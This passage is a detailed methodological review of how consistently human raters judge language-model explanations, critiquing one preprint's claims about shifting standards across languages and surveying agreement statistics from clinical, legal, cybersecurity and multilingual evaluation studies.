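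Nobody has shown that the explanations were like this, though FEVER claims tend to concern people, places and events that many readers know about, which makes the first half of the story plausible. The published averages also don't show whether a rater is inconsistent or consistently applies a rule that matters more for some texts than for others. The difference is important for a metric because, if H and L each apply a steady rule, researchers could pick one of the rules and write it into the rubric. Otherwise, a better rubric may not be enough.

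It's also unclear whether the two sets of texts were in different languages. FEVER is an English dataset. Shin refers to a "Korean FEVER cohort" and to raters applying the rubric "in a different language", but doesn't say whether anyone translated the claims, passages and explanations into Korean. The raters may have read Korean text, English text with a Korean rubric, or English throughout. Shin also doesn't give H's or L's first language. If both sets of texts were in English, the study provides little evidence about judging the same kind of text in two languages.

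### The most extreme raters were the ones who came back

H and L had the lowest and highest average scores of the ten people in the Korean group. Regression to the mean therefore makes movement toward the middle likely, even if language and subject have no effect. An extreme result usually combines a real tendency with circumstances that happened to push in the same direction, and those circumstances rarely align as closely the second time. The harshest of ten raters on one occasion will probably be fairly harsh on the next, but less of an outlier.

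Ordinary variation from one explanation to the next explains little of the change. Each average in the Korean group rests on about 30 scores, and even for the rater whose scores varied most, this variation would typically move an average by only 0.27 points. H moved by 0.80 and L by 1.40. The rest would have to come from things that affected all 30 of a rater's scores together, such as how they understood the rubric that day or how they felt about this kind of text. Those are real differences in how a person judges, and in that sense Shin is right that the averages were not stable. But the data can't show that the change in language or subject caused the movement, because a rater with an extreme average might also have moved toward the middle on a second round of Wikipedia claims.

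It would have helped if a few raters from the middle of the group had also done the biomedical set. If the scores of R3 and R6, for example, had shifted by a point or more in either direction, regression to the mean would be a poor explanation. Shin says only that H and L volunteered to do both sets. If two of the ten raters had volunteered at random, the chance that they would be the lowest and highest scorers would have been 1 in 45. This could be a coincidence, but it would be useful to know how the two came to take part twice.

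Shin also states that the shifts within raters exceeded the variance between raters. This is true of the English group, where the three average scores lie within 0.67 points of each other, but not of the Korean group, where they span 2.71 points, nearly twice L's shift.

### No items in common

The Korean group rated explanations of Wikipedia claims, and the English group rated explanations of biomedical claims. No explanation went to both groups, so any difference between them could come from the texts. Shin's statement that the groups "diverge systematically on the same items", which is the third part of the triple failure, is therefore wrong about the items being the same.

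The same problem affects part of the paper's table of pairwise kappas. Kappa compares two raters' verdicts on the same items, but K rated only biomedical explanations and R1 to R8 rated only Wikipedia ones, so kappa can't be calculated between K and any of the other eight. Shin nevertheless reports values close to zero for these pairs and treats them as a sign that agreement does not carry over between languages. If software produced these values, perhaps by matching the first row of one file with the first row of the other, they would be expected to be near zero because the paired verdicts were about unrelated items.

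In the paper's figure of the triple failure, the third result is instead that scores in the English group were rarely unanimous and often differed widely. Those results are real, but they come from the same ratings as the kappa of 0.006 and are another measure of the same disagreement. The paper therefore has good evidence for one failure, the disagreement between raters, and suggestive evidence for a second, the shifts of H and L.

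### Kappa on an ordered scale

The near-chance figures for the 1-to-5 scale come from unweighted kappa, which treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. Shin's methods section names quadratic-weighted kappa as the statistic for interpreting the ordered scale, but neither the results nor the appendix on the human study reports any weighted values.

The effect of giving credit for near misses varies from study to study. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers on a 0-to-2 scale, including for groundedness, the usual name for evidence support in systems that answer from retrieved documents. On 39 answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.848, and Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for near misses, was 0.894. The difference was small because the raters gave identical scores to about 90% of the answers and near misses were rare. Shin's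 raters seldom gave identical scores, so crediting near misses could change the result much more, and agreement could be anywhere from zero to fairly high.

One of Shin's figures suggests that it would be above zero in the English group. The highest and lowest of the three English raters' scores were at least three points apart on 25% of explanations. If the raters had chosen evenly at random among the five scores, that would have happened on 48%. They used the five scores almost equally, but not quite, and drawing at random from their pooled scores would have given about a third. So although their exact agreement was no better than chance, their scores were apparently closer together than chance would produce. This calculation is rough because it assumes that all three drew from one pool of scores, but it is consistent with the flags, on which every pair of these raters showed some agreement.

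A rater either flags an explanation or doesn't, so weighting for near misses can't explain why the Korean group agreed so little on flags. Part of the reason is that two raters, H and L, flagged at extreme rates. H flagged every explanation, which fixes kappa at zero for all nine of H's pairs. L flagged 5%, so L's kappa with a colleague who flagged half could be at most 0.10, even if the colleague also flagged everything L did. H and L account for 17 of the group's 45 pairs, so more than a third of the pairs would have been near zero whatever the other raters did.

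The other 28 pairs are those among R1 to R8. Shin stresses that eight of these pairs had negative kappas, but about half would be expected to be negative if R1 to R8 had all flagged at random. The count is weak evidence in either direction, because the pairs overlap and each kappa, based on only 30 explanations, has a margin of error of around 0.35. No pair in the study reached 0.61, where "substantial" agreement begins on the Landis and Koch scale.

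Shin has deposited the anonymised ratings with the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials. Anyone can use them to calculate weighted kappas, correlations and the ICC, which would show whether the raters disagreed about which explanations were better or only about what scores to give them.

The deposited file should also clear up some figures that can't be right as reported. L's flag rate of 5.0% would mean one and a half of 30 explanations. L's average of 4.68 is also impossible, because 30 whole-number scores average 4.67 if they total 140 and 4.70 if they total 141. In the English group, K's flag rate of 48.1% isn't a whole number out of 200. Missing ratings, duplicate ratings or half points could produce such figures, but the paper mentions none of them. The errors are probably small, but the claim about shifting standards depends on only two people, and L is one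 of them.

### Fifteen explanations and six model judges

Shin also ran a small comparison, which he labels exploratory, between people and model judges. It used 15 explanations from the human study that, according to the paper's theory, should be unfaithful to the evidence. The human raters identified none of them. Six language models, prompted to audit the same explanations without any examples, identified an average of six each. The best, Llama-3-70B, identified nine. All six models were at least a year old when the paper appeared, so newer ones might do better.

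The conclusion depends on whether the 15 explanations really were unfaithful. Shin based that label on a theorem about debates between copies of a model, without having anyone check the explanations against the evidence. In these debates, the copies read the evidence once, at the start, and then see only each other's messages, so the messages can't, on average, gain information about the evidence from one round to the next and may lose some.

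The theorem concerns averages over many debates, so it can't establish whether any particular explanation goes beyond its evidence. An explanation can also lose information without making an unsupported claim. If a debate about the King item ended with only "Los Angeles County is the most populous county", the explanation would have lost most of what the passages contain, but the sentence would still follow from passage 2. A rater who passed it would be right, but Shin's scoring would count that as a miss. The result of 0 out of 15 may show that people overlook unsupported claims, or that the theory mislabelled explanations that were fine.

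The sample also had no sound explanations in it, so the test can't detect false alarms, and a judge that flagged every text would get 15 out of 15. The model judges' six hits could reflect better reading or just a greater readiness to find fault.

It's also unclear how the human score came to be zero. H flagged every Wikipedia explanation and 72% of the biomedical ones, so unless the sample contained only explanations that H had passed, at least one person flagged at least one of them. Shin must have combined the raters' verdicts, perhaps by majority or by average score, but doesn't explain the rule. The people might have beaten the models under a different rule. Shin describes the outcome as a sixfold improvement, but an improvement on a score of zero can't be expressed as a multiple. The comparison used only 15 items and had no independent answer key, so it justifies little more than running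 a proper test.

### The rubric and the people

All eleven raters used one rubric, which the paper describes only as "calibrated against" the Landis and Koch table. It is unclear what that means, because the table labels kappa values and researchers use it after the rating is over. A rater couldn't use it to decide whether an explanation with one invented claim in eight deserves a 2 or a 4. *KTRL+F* (2023), which tests searches within documents, uses the table in the normal way. Its annotators answered three questions about each item, and the researchers calculated kappas of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.72 for the three questions, then looked up the matching labels in the table.

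Perhaps Shin trained raters in a pilot round until their kappa reached a certain band. If so, the final results would be very surprising, and the pilot figures would be worth publishing. Or perhaps the phrase only means that Shin used the table to interpret the results. The raters may then have had little guidance on what the five scores meant, and their low agreement on the scale would be unsurprising. This would also fit the better agreement on the English flags, since "at least one unsupported claim" includes its own definition and "3 out of 5" doesn't. Without the text of the rubric, we can't tell whether agreement was low because people can't apply a clear standard or because these raters weren't given one.

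People can agree about Wikipedia claims when the question is well defined. When Thorne and colleagues built FEVER, five annotators labeled each of 7,506 claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or not settled by it, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. The annotators had to find the evidence themselves, but judging a single short claim is much simpler than judging several steps of model reasoning. Their agreement is compatible with Shin's result, but makes it unlikely that something about the Wikipedia material itself keeps people from agreeing.

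One sentence in the paper refers to "the same expert" reaching different judgements on different texts, but "expert" doesn't fit recruits without specialised training. The paper doesn't report what the raters had studied or whether H, L and K could follow a biomedical abstract. A rater without a biomedical background might flag a claim because its wording looks unfamiliar, or pass it because it looks authoritative, and either habit would lower agreement on SciFact. The results therefore can't show how biomedical researchers would have rated the same 200 explanations.

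The paper is also a preprint by a single author, Shin, who designed the study, analysed it and proposed the metric that looks better if human ratings are unreliable. Shin declares no conflicts of interest and published the ratings, which was the right way to address such doubts. The published figures give good reason to distrust 1-to-5 scores from untrained recruits using an unpublished rubric, but they are much weaker evidence that a person's standards change with the language.

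## How far do specialists agree about model reasoning in their own field?

Shin's recruits had no specialist training, so we can't tell from their near-chance scores whether doctors, lawyers or security analysts would agree better about model output in their own fields. Five studies from 2026 report agreement among such specialists, or at least among raters the researchers treat as competent in the subject, with figures from −0.04 to 0.92. Much of that range comes from differences in the mix of good and bad texts and in what the raters had to judge, such as whether a medical answer is correct, whether a passage supports a verdict, or how well a chatbot writes.

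### Correct or incorrect

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), had ten physicians grade the answers that five language models gave to 200 questions. Each question had a blank for the model to fill and came from flashcards that German students use to prepare for a state medical examination. The doctors saw the question, the five answers and the flashcard's own answer. They marked each model answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. An answer was incorrect if it contained an error, left out something necessary or was too vague to assess. The doctors worked alone and didn't discuss their standards.

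On average, a pair of these doctors gave the same verdict on 84% of answers, and the mean kappa over all 45 pairs was 0.61. Mean kappa for individual models ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The prevalence problem also affects these results. Doctors agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66).

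The disagreement rate was similar on a much larger set. Philipp and colleagues collected two doctors' verdicts on each of 18,000 further answers. Although the doctors could see the expected answer, they disagreed in 2,770 cases (15%), and another doctor had to step in. The two doctors probably differed over how much an answer could omit, or how loosely it could be worded, and still be correct.

Doctors agree more with the majority of a group than with a single colleague. When Philipp and colleagues compared each doctor's judgments with the majority judgment of the other nine, mean kappa rose to 0.71, because a majority vote removes most individual mistakes.

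The doctors' agreement of 0.61 would probably have been a little lower if they had all had to give a verdict, because the calculation leaves out every answer on which either doctor in a pair abstained. The median doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. On the hardest questions, about a quarter of the doctors abstained on 41% or more of the answers.

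The abstentions also show that "their own field" applies only loosely to these raters. All ten were co-authors, and eight of the ten physicians on the author list work in neurology departments, but the examination covers all of medicine. A neurologist grading an answer about obstetrics knows far more than a lay reader but isn't a specialist in the subject.

Agreement was much higher in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* by Ai, He and Guo (2026), which tests ways of shrinking the working memory that a model keeps of its earlier text. A model with less memory might still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a model judge labelled the reasoning in each output as fully correct or not. A person labelled 400 outputs to check the judge, and a second person labelled 50 of those. The two people agreed on 48 of the 50 (kappa = 0.92).

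The tasks were contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions, clinical calculations and searches through long documents, all with known final answers. The study was looking for right answers with bad reasoning, so raters couldn't judge the reasoning by the answer alone. But the listed faults were fairly concrete, and a rater can often find them by redoing the step: a wrong setup, an invalid formula, a step that doesn't follow, or a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. Ai and colleagues describe the main auditor as a graduate-level researcher familiar with mathematical, scientific and long-document tasks, so the highest agreement in any of these studies comes from capable generalists rather than subject specialists.

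With only 50 outputs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.92 runs from roughly 0.81 to 1. The 0.92 also comes from one pair of people, who may happen to think alike, whereas the doctors' 0.61 is an average over 45 pairs. The mix of items matters less here. A kappa of 0.92 at 96% agreement implies that the outputs split about evenly between sound and faulty reasoning, which is the most favourable mix for kappa. Philipp and colleagues also calculated a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, and the doctors scored 0.68 on it. Most of the gap therefore remains when chance agreement is 50% in both studies.

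Correctness is harder to judge without an answer key. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), three medical professionals with expertise in maternal health rated a chatbot's answers to real questions from pregnant women in India. The questions were often short and vague. On a three-point scale for medical correctness, quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.45 across the three pairs of raters and ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. Because this kappa is weighted, it isn't directly comparable with the doctors' 0.61.

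The sample was also small. Only 18 of the 59 answers were rated by all three specialists, while 25 were rated by two and 16 by one. One pair's kappa was calculated from just 18 answers. The chatbot's average correctness score was 1.32, where 1 is the best possible, so there were few bad answers on which to test whether the specialists agreed.

### Does the conclusion follow from the reasoning?

None of those judgements is quite evidence support. Two other studies come closer to it.

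In *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four experts rated 100 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, on cybersecurity questions. One score, "conclusion support", measured whether the final answer followed from the analysis, from 0 (the analysis contradicted the answer or failed to support it) to 2 (the answer clearly followed). The other, "directional consistency", measured whether confidence moved steadily toward the answer or the trace reversed or contradicted itself. Both scores compare parts of the same text, so a trace that invents a software vulnerability and then reasons from it without error could get full marks, even though a rater checking it against outside evidence would have to flag it.

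Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for conclusion support and 0.51 for directional consistency. Ma and colleagues point out that alpha is lowered because most traces were good, with 81% and 88% of ratings, respectively, at the maximum. The four ratings of a trace were within one point of each other on 96% and 97% of traces.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because four ratings on a scale from 0 to 2 fail that test only if one expert gives a 0 and another gives a 2. If the experts had picked scores at random, using each score as often as the published averages imply they did, they would still have been within one point on about 79% of traces for conclusion support and 82% for directional consistency. The experts did better than chance, but by less than the 96% figure suggests.

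The bad traces are better evidence that the experts saw the same problems. Eleven of the 100 traces got a 0 for conclusion support from at least one expert. Only four of those also got a 2 from another expert, so every expert saw at least a partial weakness in the other seven. The averages imply about 23 zeros, or roughly two for each of the eleven traces. In Shin's Korean group, by contrast, one rater flagged every explanation and another flagged almost none.

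The four experts also agreed about groups of traces. Ma and colleagues had sorted the traces into fifths by an automatic score of how much a model's confidence in its answer builds up during the reasoning. The experts didn't see this score, but each gave the lowest fifth the lowest average ratings.

Much of the disagreement about directional consistency came from one expert, who agreed least with the others. Without that expert, alpha rises from 0.51 to 0.68 for directional consistency, but only from 0.59 to 0.61 for conclusion support. Removing the rater who agrees least after seeing the ratings will usually raise agreement, so the higher figures aren't a fair estimate for a new panel. But they show how much an agreement figure from three or four people depends on who they are.

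Ma and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.89 on both criteria. This is the ICC for the average of all four experts' ratings, which suits their analysis because it uses those averages. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single expert's ratings is about 0.67.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome classification*, describe a disagreement between a lawyer and software, not between lawyers as the title might suggest. They trained a model to predict, from the facts of a case, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the snippets of text that had supposedly driven each prediction.

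One lawyer read only the selected passages and judged, yes or no, whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Each of the ten cases had three sets of passages, one selected by ISR, one by MaRC and one by a colleague. The ISR passages failed both tests in nine cases and the MaRC passages in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The colleague had chosen whole paragraphs or long passages, which were sufficient far more often.

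Only one lawyer judged the 30 documents, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Namazov and colleagues did measure agreement earlier, while training their raters on five other cases. Four legal experts had labelled three pilot decisions, met to resolve their differences and rewritten the guidelines. They then judged snippets one at a time, taking about an hour per decision. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for 159 MaRC snippets and 0.53 for 170 ISR snippets. The team later dropped these single-snippet judgements because one snippet gives so little information about a case, and the main study doesn't use them. The agreement figures may therefore not carry over to judging a whole set of snippets together.

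Did the experts judge the ISR snippets less consistently? By majority vote, only 13 of the MaRC snippets and 8 of the ISR snippets supported a violation. If the individual verdicts split in about the same proportions, both alphas correspond to pairs of lawyers agreeing on about 96% of snippets. That is the same raw agreement as the two people who checked reasoning for Ai and colleagues:

| | Share of positive verdicts | Pairs agree on | A second rater confirms a positive verdict | Kappa or alpha |
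|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning, fully correct | about 50% | 96% | about 96% | 0.92 |
| MaRC snippets, support a violation | 8% | about 96% | about 75% | 0.73 |
| ISR snippets, support a violation | 5% | about 96% | about 55% | 0.53 |

The lawyers gave matching verdicts as often as the other pair did, but many of those verdicts were easy. Rejecting a snippet such as "000 . 8 . on 28" takes no legal skill. The lawyers agreed much less on the few snippets that might support a violation, where legal judgement matters. When one lawyer thought an ISR snippet gave some support, a second would have agreed only a little more than half the time. These confirmation rates are estimates from very few snippets, but they matter more than the 96% agreement to anyone tuning a metric to recognise good support.

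### Difficulty and communication

Agreement was lowest where raters had no answer or text to check against. The ten German physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Alpha for difficulty was 0.21, even with credit for near misses, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The same people judged the same questions, so the raters' training or diligence can't explain the gap. A neurologist may find a question about seizures easy and one about newborns hard, while a paediatrician finds the reverse. Their ratings would count as disagreement even though both reported their experience accurately.

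The doctors rated few of the questions as hard, which also limits alpha. In the full set of 3,800 questions, nearly half had an average difficulty in the bottom quarter of the scale, and only 4% were in the top quarter.

In the maternal health study, weighted kappa for communication quality averaged 0.14, and one pair of specialists scored −0.04. Jha and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the subjectivity of judging tone, clarity and alarmism. Weighted kappa averaged 0.37 for "localization", meaning whether an answer suits the user's language and culture, but that figure is especially unreliable because one pair had only eight answers in common.

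Subjectivity is probably only part of the explanation. Jha and colleagues also compared each specialist's score with the average of the others, and found that 78% of correctness scores and 72% of communication scores were within half a point of it. The gap between the two judgements is much smaller on this measure than on kappa, as one would expect if most answers were about equally well written. The communication score also combined readability, flow and tone, so two specialists could both be right and still score an answer differently if one disliked its tone and the other found it easy to read.

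These low figures are weak evidence about whether specialists can judge if a model's reasoning is supported, but they show the risk of a rubric that has raters assess only whether an explanation is "faithful".

### What goes with higher agreement

The table sets out the studies by judgement, from the most clear-cut to the least.

| Judgement | Study | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
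| Reasoning fully correct or not | Ai and colleagues | 2 people, not clearly specialists | 50 outputs | Kappa 0.92 |
| Short answer correct or not | Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | 1,000 answers | Mean kappa 0.61 |
| Snippet supports a violation or not | Namazov and colleagues | Legal experts | 159 and 170 snippets | Alpha 0.73 and 0.53 |
| Answer follows from the analysis, 0 to 2 | Ma and colleagues | 4 experts | 100 traces | Alpha 0.59 |
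| Reasoning moves in one direction, 0 to 2 | Ma and colleagues | 4 experts | 100 traces | Alpha 0.51 |
| Medical correctness, 1 to 3 | Jha and colleagues | 3 specialists | 18 to 39 answers per pair | Weighted kappa 0.45 |
| Suits language and culture, 1 to 3 | Jha and colleagues | 3 specialists | 8 to 22 answers per pair | Weighted kappa 0.37 |
| Difficulty of the question, 3 levels | Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | 200 questions | Alpha 0.21 |
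| Communication quality, 1 to 3 | Jha and colleagues | 3 specialists | 18 to 39 answers per pair | Weighted kappa 0.14 |

Differences of about 0.1 between rows aren't meaningful, because the statistics, scales and samples all differ. Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy because the raters stay the same. In two cases, raters agreed more on the question with a factual answer. Physicians agreed far more on correctness than on difficulty, and maternal health specialists agreed more on correctness than on communication.

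Having a reference to check against probably helps raters agree much more often, but it doesn't eliminate disagreement. The physicians had the expected answer and still disagreed on one answer in six. A reference can also lead raters to agree on a wrong verdict, for example if a flashcard is out of date. People who rate evidence support are in a similar position to the physicians, since they can check the passages but still have to decide how much an explanation can add or leave out.

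A narrow criterion seems to help too. The legal guidelines counted a snippet as support if it gave any support at all, and they specified when raters could look up the meaning of a pronoun or defined term elsewhere in the judgment. These rules leave much less to personal taste than a score for tone and flow does. But the cybersecurity study's question about conclusion support was also narrow, and alpha was only 0.59.

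Part of the reason is the prevalence problem, since most of those traces were good. None of the five studies varied the reference, the criterion or the mix of items separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Does expertise itself raise agreement?

None of these studies had lay people rate the same items as the specialists, so they can't show directly whether expertise improves agreement. Comparing results across studies doesn't help much either. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61, higher than the 0.58 that Shin's best pair reached on the unsupported-claim flag. But FEVER's annotators, who needed no professional training, reached 0.68 when checking Wikipedia claims with three possible verdicts. People can evidently agree well without expertise when the question is clear, and the maternal health study suggests that expertise doesn't ensure good agreement when the question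 is vague.

Training should raise agreement on some items. For example, most statisticians would spot the problem with the confidence interval in the claim that "the drug reduces deaths", while lay readers might guess or rely on how confident the explanation sounds.

But lay readers could also agree because they all miss the same fault. If ten lay readers pass the claim about the drug and seven of ten statisticians flag it, the statisticians agree less, but their ratings are much more useful. A study that found lower agreement among specialists would not show that they are worse raters unless it also checked independently which verdicts were right.

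Specialists may also be better at knowing when they can't judge, which agreement figures don't show. The physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. A rubric that requires a verdict loses this information and records something closer to a guess.

All of these figures compare one expert with another, so even the better ones don't show that an individual specialist applies a steady standard.

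## Does agreement depend on the language and subject of the text?

A few studies keep the rubric fixed and report agreement separately for each subject or language. Agreement varies in these studies, but the raters or the texts usually change too, so the cause of the variation is usually unclear. Most agreement studies publish a single figure for a single kind of text, so they can't test whether raters are equally strict with texts about finance and health, or with texts in English and Hindi.

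### Agreement by subject

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, analysed human ratings of 1,182 answers that 27 language models gave to questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer on three criteria:

- Task quality, from 0 to 2, is whether the answer does what the question asked, which a rater can verify.
- Linguistic acceptability, from 0 to 2, is whether the answer reads as grammatical and natural to a native speaker.
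- Hallucination, yes or no, is whether the answer contains unsupported content.

The last criterion is close to Shin's unsupported-claim flag. But the paper mentions no passages for raters to check the answers against, so "unsupported" probably meant unsupported by anything the rater knew. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Health (284 answers) | Finance (323 answers) | Everyday life (575 answers) |
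|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Hallucination | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Agreement depends more on the criterion than on the subject. For any one criterion, the correlation differs by at most 0.07 between subjects, which could easily be chance. Within each subject, the correlations for the best and worst criteria differ by 0.12 to 0.15.

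Mukherjee and colleagues' figures imply that the rarer hallucination verdict made up roughly 30–40% of labels in every subject, so a lopsided sample doesn't explain the low agreement. The yes-or-no scale may explain part of the gap between hallucination and task quality, since reducing a graded judgement to yes or no usually lowers a correlation. But raters also agreed less on linguistic acceptability than on task quality, even though both used the same three-point scale.

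Subject seemed to matter much more in a study of ordinary text, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* by Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026). Twenty-four students of linguistics and translation read transcripts of TED talks on eleven subjects. They marked whether each sentence was evaluative, meaning that it expressed a feeling or an assessment. If it was, they also marked whether it expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. The task is a useful analogy for rating explanations because both require people to apply written guidelines to sentences whose meaning is sometimes only implied.

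Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was above 0.50 (kappa) for entertainment, politics, education and technology, but much lower for history and psychology. Agreement on the type of evaluation ranged from −0.04 to 0.54 (alpha), depending on the subject and the type.

However, each subject had its own pair of students and only two talks. The low agreement on history could come from the subject, those two talks or those two students. Imamovic and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of students affected the results. They also suspect that some students didn't understand the specialised talks, but they can't test this with their design. Mukherjee and colleagues had three raters for each combination of subject and language, but it is unclear whether they were the same people throughout.

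The TED study also shows that high agreement on a subject can mislead. A trained linguist labelled 40 sentences per subject as a reference. The two students had agreed with each other more on entertainment than on almost any other subject, but agreement on entertainment was among the lowest once the linguist's labels were included. The students had apparently interpreted the sentences in a similar way that the linguist didn't share.

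### Agreement by language

Mukherjee and colleagues also give the correlation between raters for each language.

| Language | Answers | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 300 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 166 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Tamil | 150 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Bengali | 144 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Malayalam | 130 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
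| Kannada | 121 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Marathi | 111 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Odia | 60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Agreement on task quality is between 0.44 and 0.52 for six of the eight languages. The clearest exception is Odia, which has the smallest sample, at 60 answers. At that size, the correlation between two raters has a margin of error of about ±0.25, and somewhat less when averaged over three pairs of raters. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that figures from samples this small are noisy.

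Agreement on hallucination ranged from 0.20 in Tamil to 0.53 in Malayalam, a difference that is probably too large to be sampling error alone. But it doesn't show that Tamil texts are harder to judge in general, because the Tamil raters agreed on task quality as well as the Hindi raters did. Three other people rating the same Tamil answers might have agreed more about hallucination.

*MEMERAG* (2025) is closer to the judgement that Shin's raters made. It is a multilingual test set for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Annotators labelled each sentence of an answer for faithfulness, meaning whether the evidence supported it. *MEMERAG* reports agreement for both a few broad labels and a more detailed set, using Gwet's AC1, which can remain high when most sentences get the same label.

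| Language | Annotators | Sentences | AC1, broad labels | AC1, detailed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| German | 3 | 31 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| French | 3 | 23 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 3 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Hindi | 3 | 17 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| English, larger set | 5 | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German, larger set | 5 | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The samples in the first five rows are too small to establish that detailed labels work well in English and badly in Hindi, even though the figures suggest it. Three annotators labelling 13 sentences produce only 39 pairs of verdicts, so if one annotator changes one label on a unanimous sentence, raw agreement falls by 5 percentage points. On the detailed labels, English was well ahead of German in the small set but slightly behind in the larger one. The two sets aren't fully comparable, because annotators of the larger one couldn't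 label a sentence as too challenging to determine.

On the broad labels, agreement was 0.08 or 0.09 higher for English than for German in both sets, so there may be a small real difference between the two groups of annotators or their texts. The choice of labels made a much bigger difference. In every row, agreement was at least 0.28 lower on the detailed labels than on the broad ones.

### Models don't reason equally well in every language

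Even if the same people rated every language, lower scores in one language might only mean that the model wrote worse explanations in it. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five code-writing models produce 12,500 comments describing what code does, 2,500 in each of five languages. For each language, a rater with programming experience and native-level command of the language marked the comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Across the five models, the raters marked 64% of comments as correct in English, 47% in Dutch, 39% in Polish, 28% in Greek and 12% in Chinese.

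The models may really have been that much worse in Chinese, or whoever judged the Chinese comments may have been stricter. The code files also differed between languages. Katzy and colleagues had the judges agree on definitions of each type of error over five rounds of discussion. This should have reduced differences in strictness, but no one judged all the languages.

The Greek comments had 979 linguistic errors, compared with 66 in the English ones, and other Greek speakers could check most of the Greek errors. The Chinese comments had 17 linguistic errors, but the judges marked 413 of the comments as missing details, compared with 19 in English. How much detail a comment needs is partly a matter of opinion, so a judge's strictness could explain more of the low score in Chinese than in Greek.

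Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found differences between languages without using human ratings. They gave models the same school maths problems in eleven languages and steered the models to reason in the language of the problem. Then they swapped the reasoning between languages and had the models answer again. One model's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell from about 0.9 to 0.40 with the Telugu reasoning, and its accuracy on the Telugu problems rose from about 0.3 to 0.87 with the Chinese reasoning.

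The problems were translations of each other, so the Telugu reasoning was either worse or harder for the model to use, and it seems to have been both. When Zhao and colleagues translated Telugu or Swahili reasoning into English first, the model usually did better than with the original wording, even though the content was supposed to be the same. A rater would be right to score the Telugu reasoning lower, at least to the extent that its content was worse.

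Causal faithfulness also differs between languages. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small models on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one test, they replaced a single word of the model's reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mostly require knowledge, such as those about medicine or religion, this made the model less confident in its original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, the language with the least training text. Maths and logic questions showed no such trend.

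In three of Resck and colleagues' four tests, causal faithfulness on knowledge questions rose as the amount of text available in a language fell. The fourth test, which cut the reasoning short, did not show this. They think a model can often recall the answer in English and ignore its own reasoning, but has less to recall in Yoruba and so depends on the reasoning more. The Yoruba results cover only the 35% of outputs that were valid, compared with 97% in English.

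Zhao and colleagues likewise found that models generally rely more on their reasoning outside English, though less so as models get larger. When they planted a wrong number in the last sentence of the reasoning, one model gave that number as its answer 12% of the time in English and 40–61% in the other ten languages. Another model showed no such gap, so the pattern may not hold for newer or larger systems.

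Readers can't see causal faithfulness, so it can't directly change their ratings. But the same cause might also change the text they rate. A model that can answer from memory in English may add remembered facts to its explanation, as in sentence 3 of the King example, but have fewer to add in Yoruba. Raters would then flag more explanations in English even if they applied the same standards to both languages. They could instead flag more in Yoruba if models make up more facts when they have fewer to recall. Resck and colleagues didn't measure evidence support, so their results don't show which is more common.

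### Separating the rater from the language

To find out whether raters change their standards, researchers need the same people to judge the same explanations in both languages. Each rating is then a sum of five parts:

rating = item quality + rater severity + language effect + rater-by-language interaction + error

Item quality is how well the evidence supports the explanation, and it's the same for every rater and translation. Rater severity is how far a rater's scores are above or below the average in every language, and it's negative for a harsh rater. The language effect is the change in scores that all raters share between one language and the other. The rater-by-language interaction is the difference between one rater's change and that shared change. Error is all remaining variation, including any that would appear if a rater scored the same version again.

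Suppose raters A and B score four explanations in English. A translator then puts the explanations and their passages into French, and both raters score them again. The table gives the English scores and two possible sets of French scores.

| | Rater A's scores | A's average | Rater B's scores | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| French, outcome 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
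| French, outcome 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |

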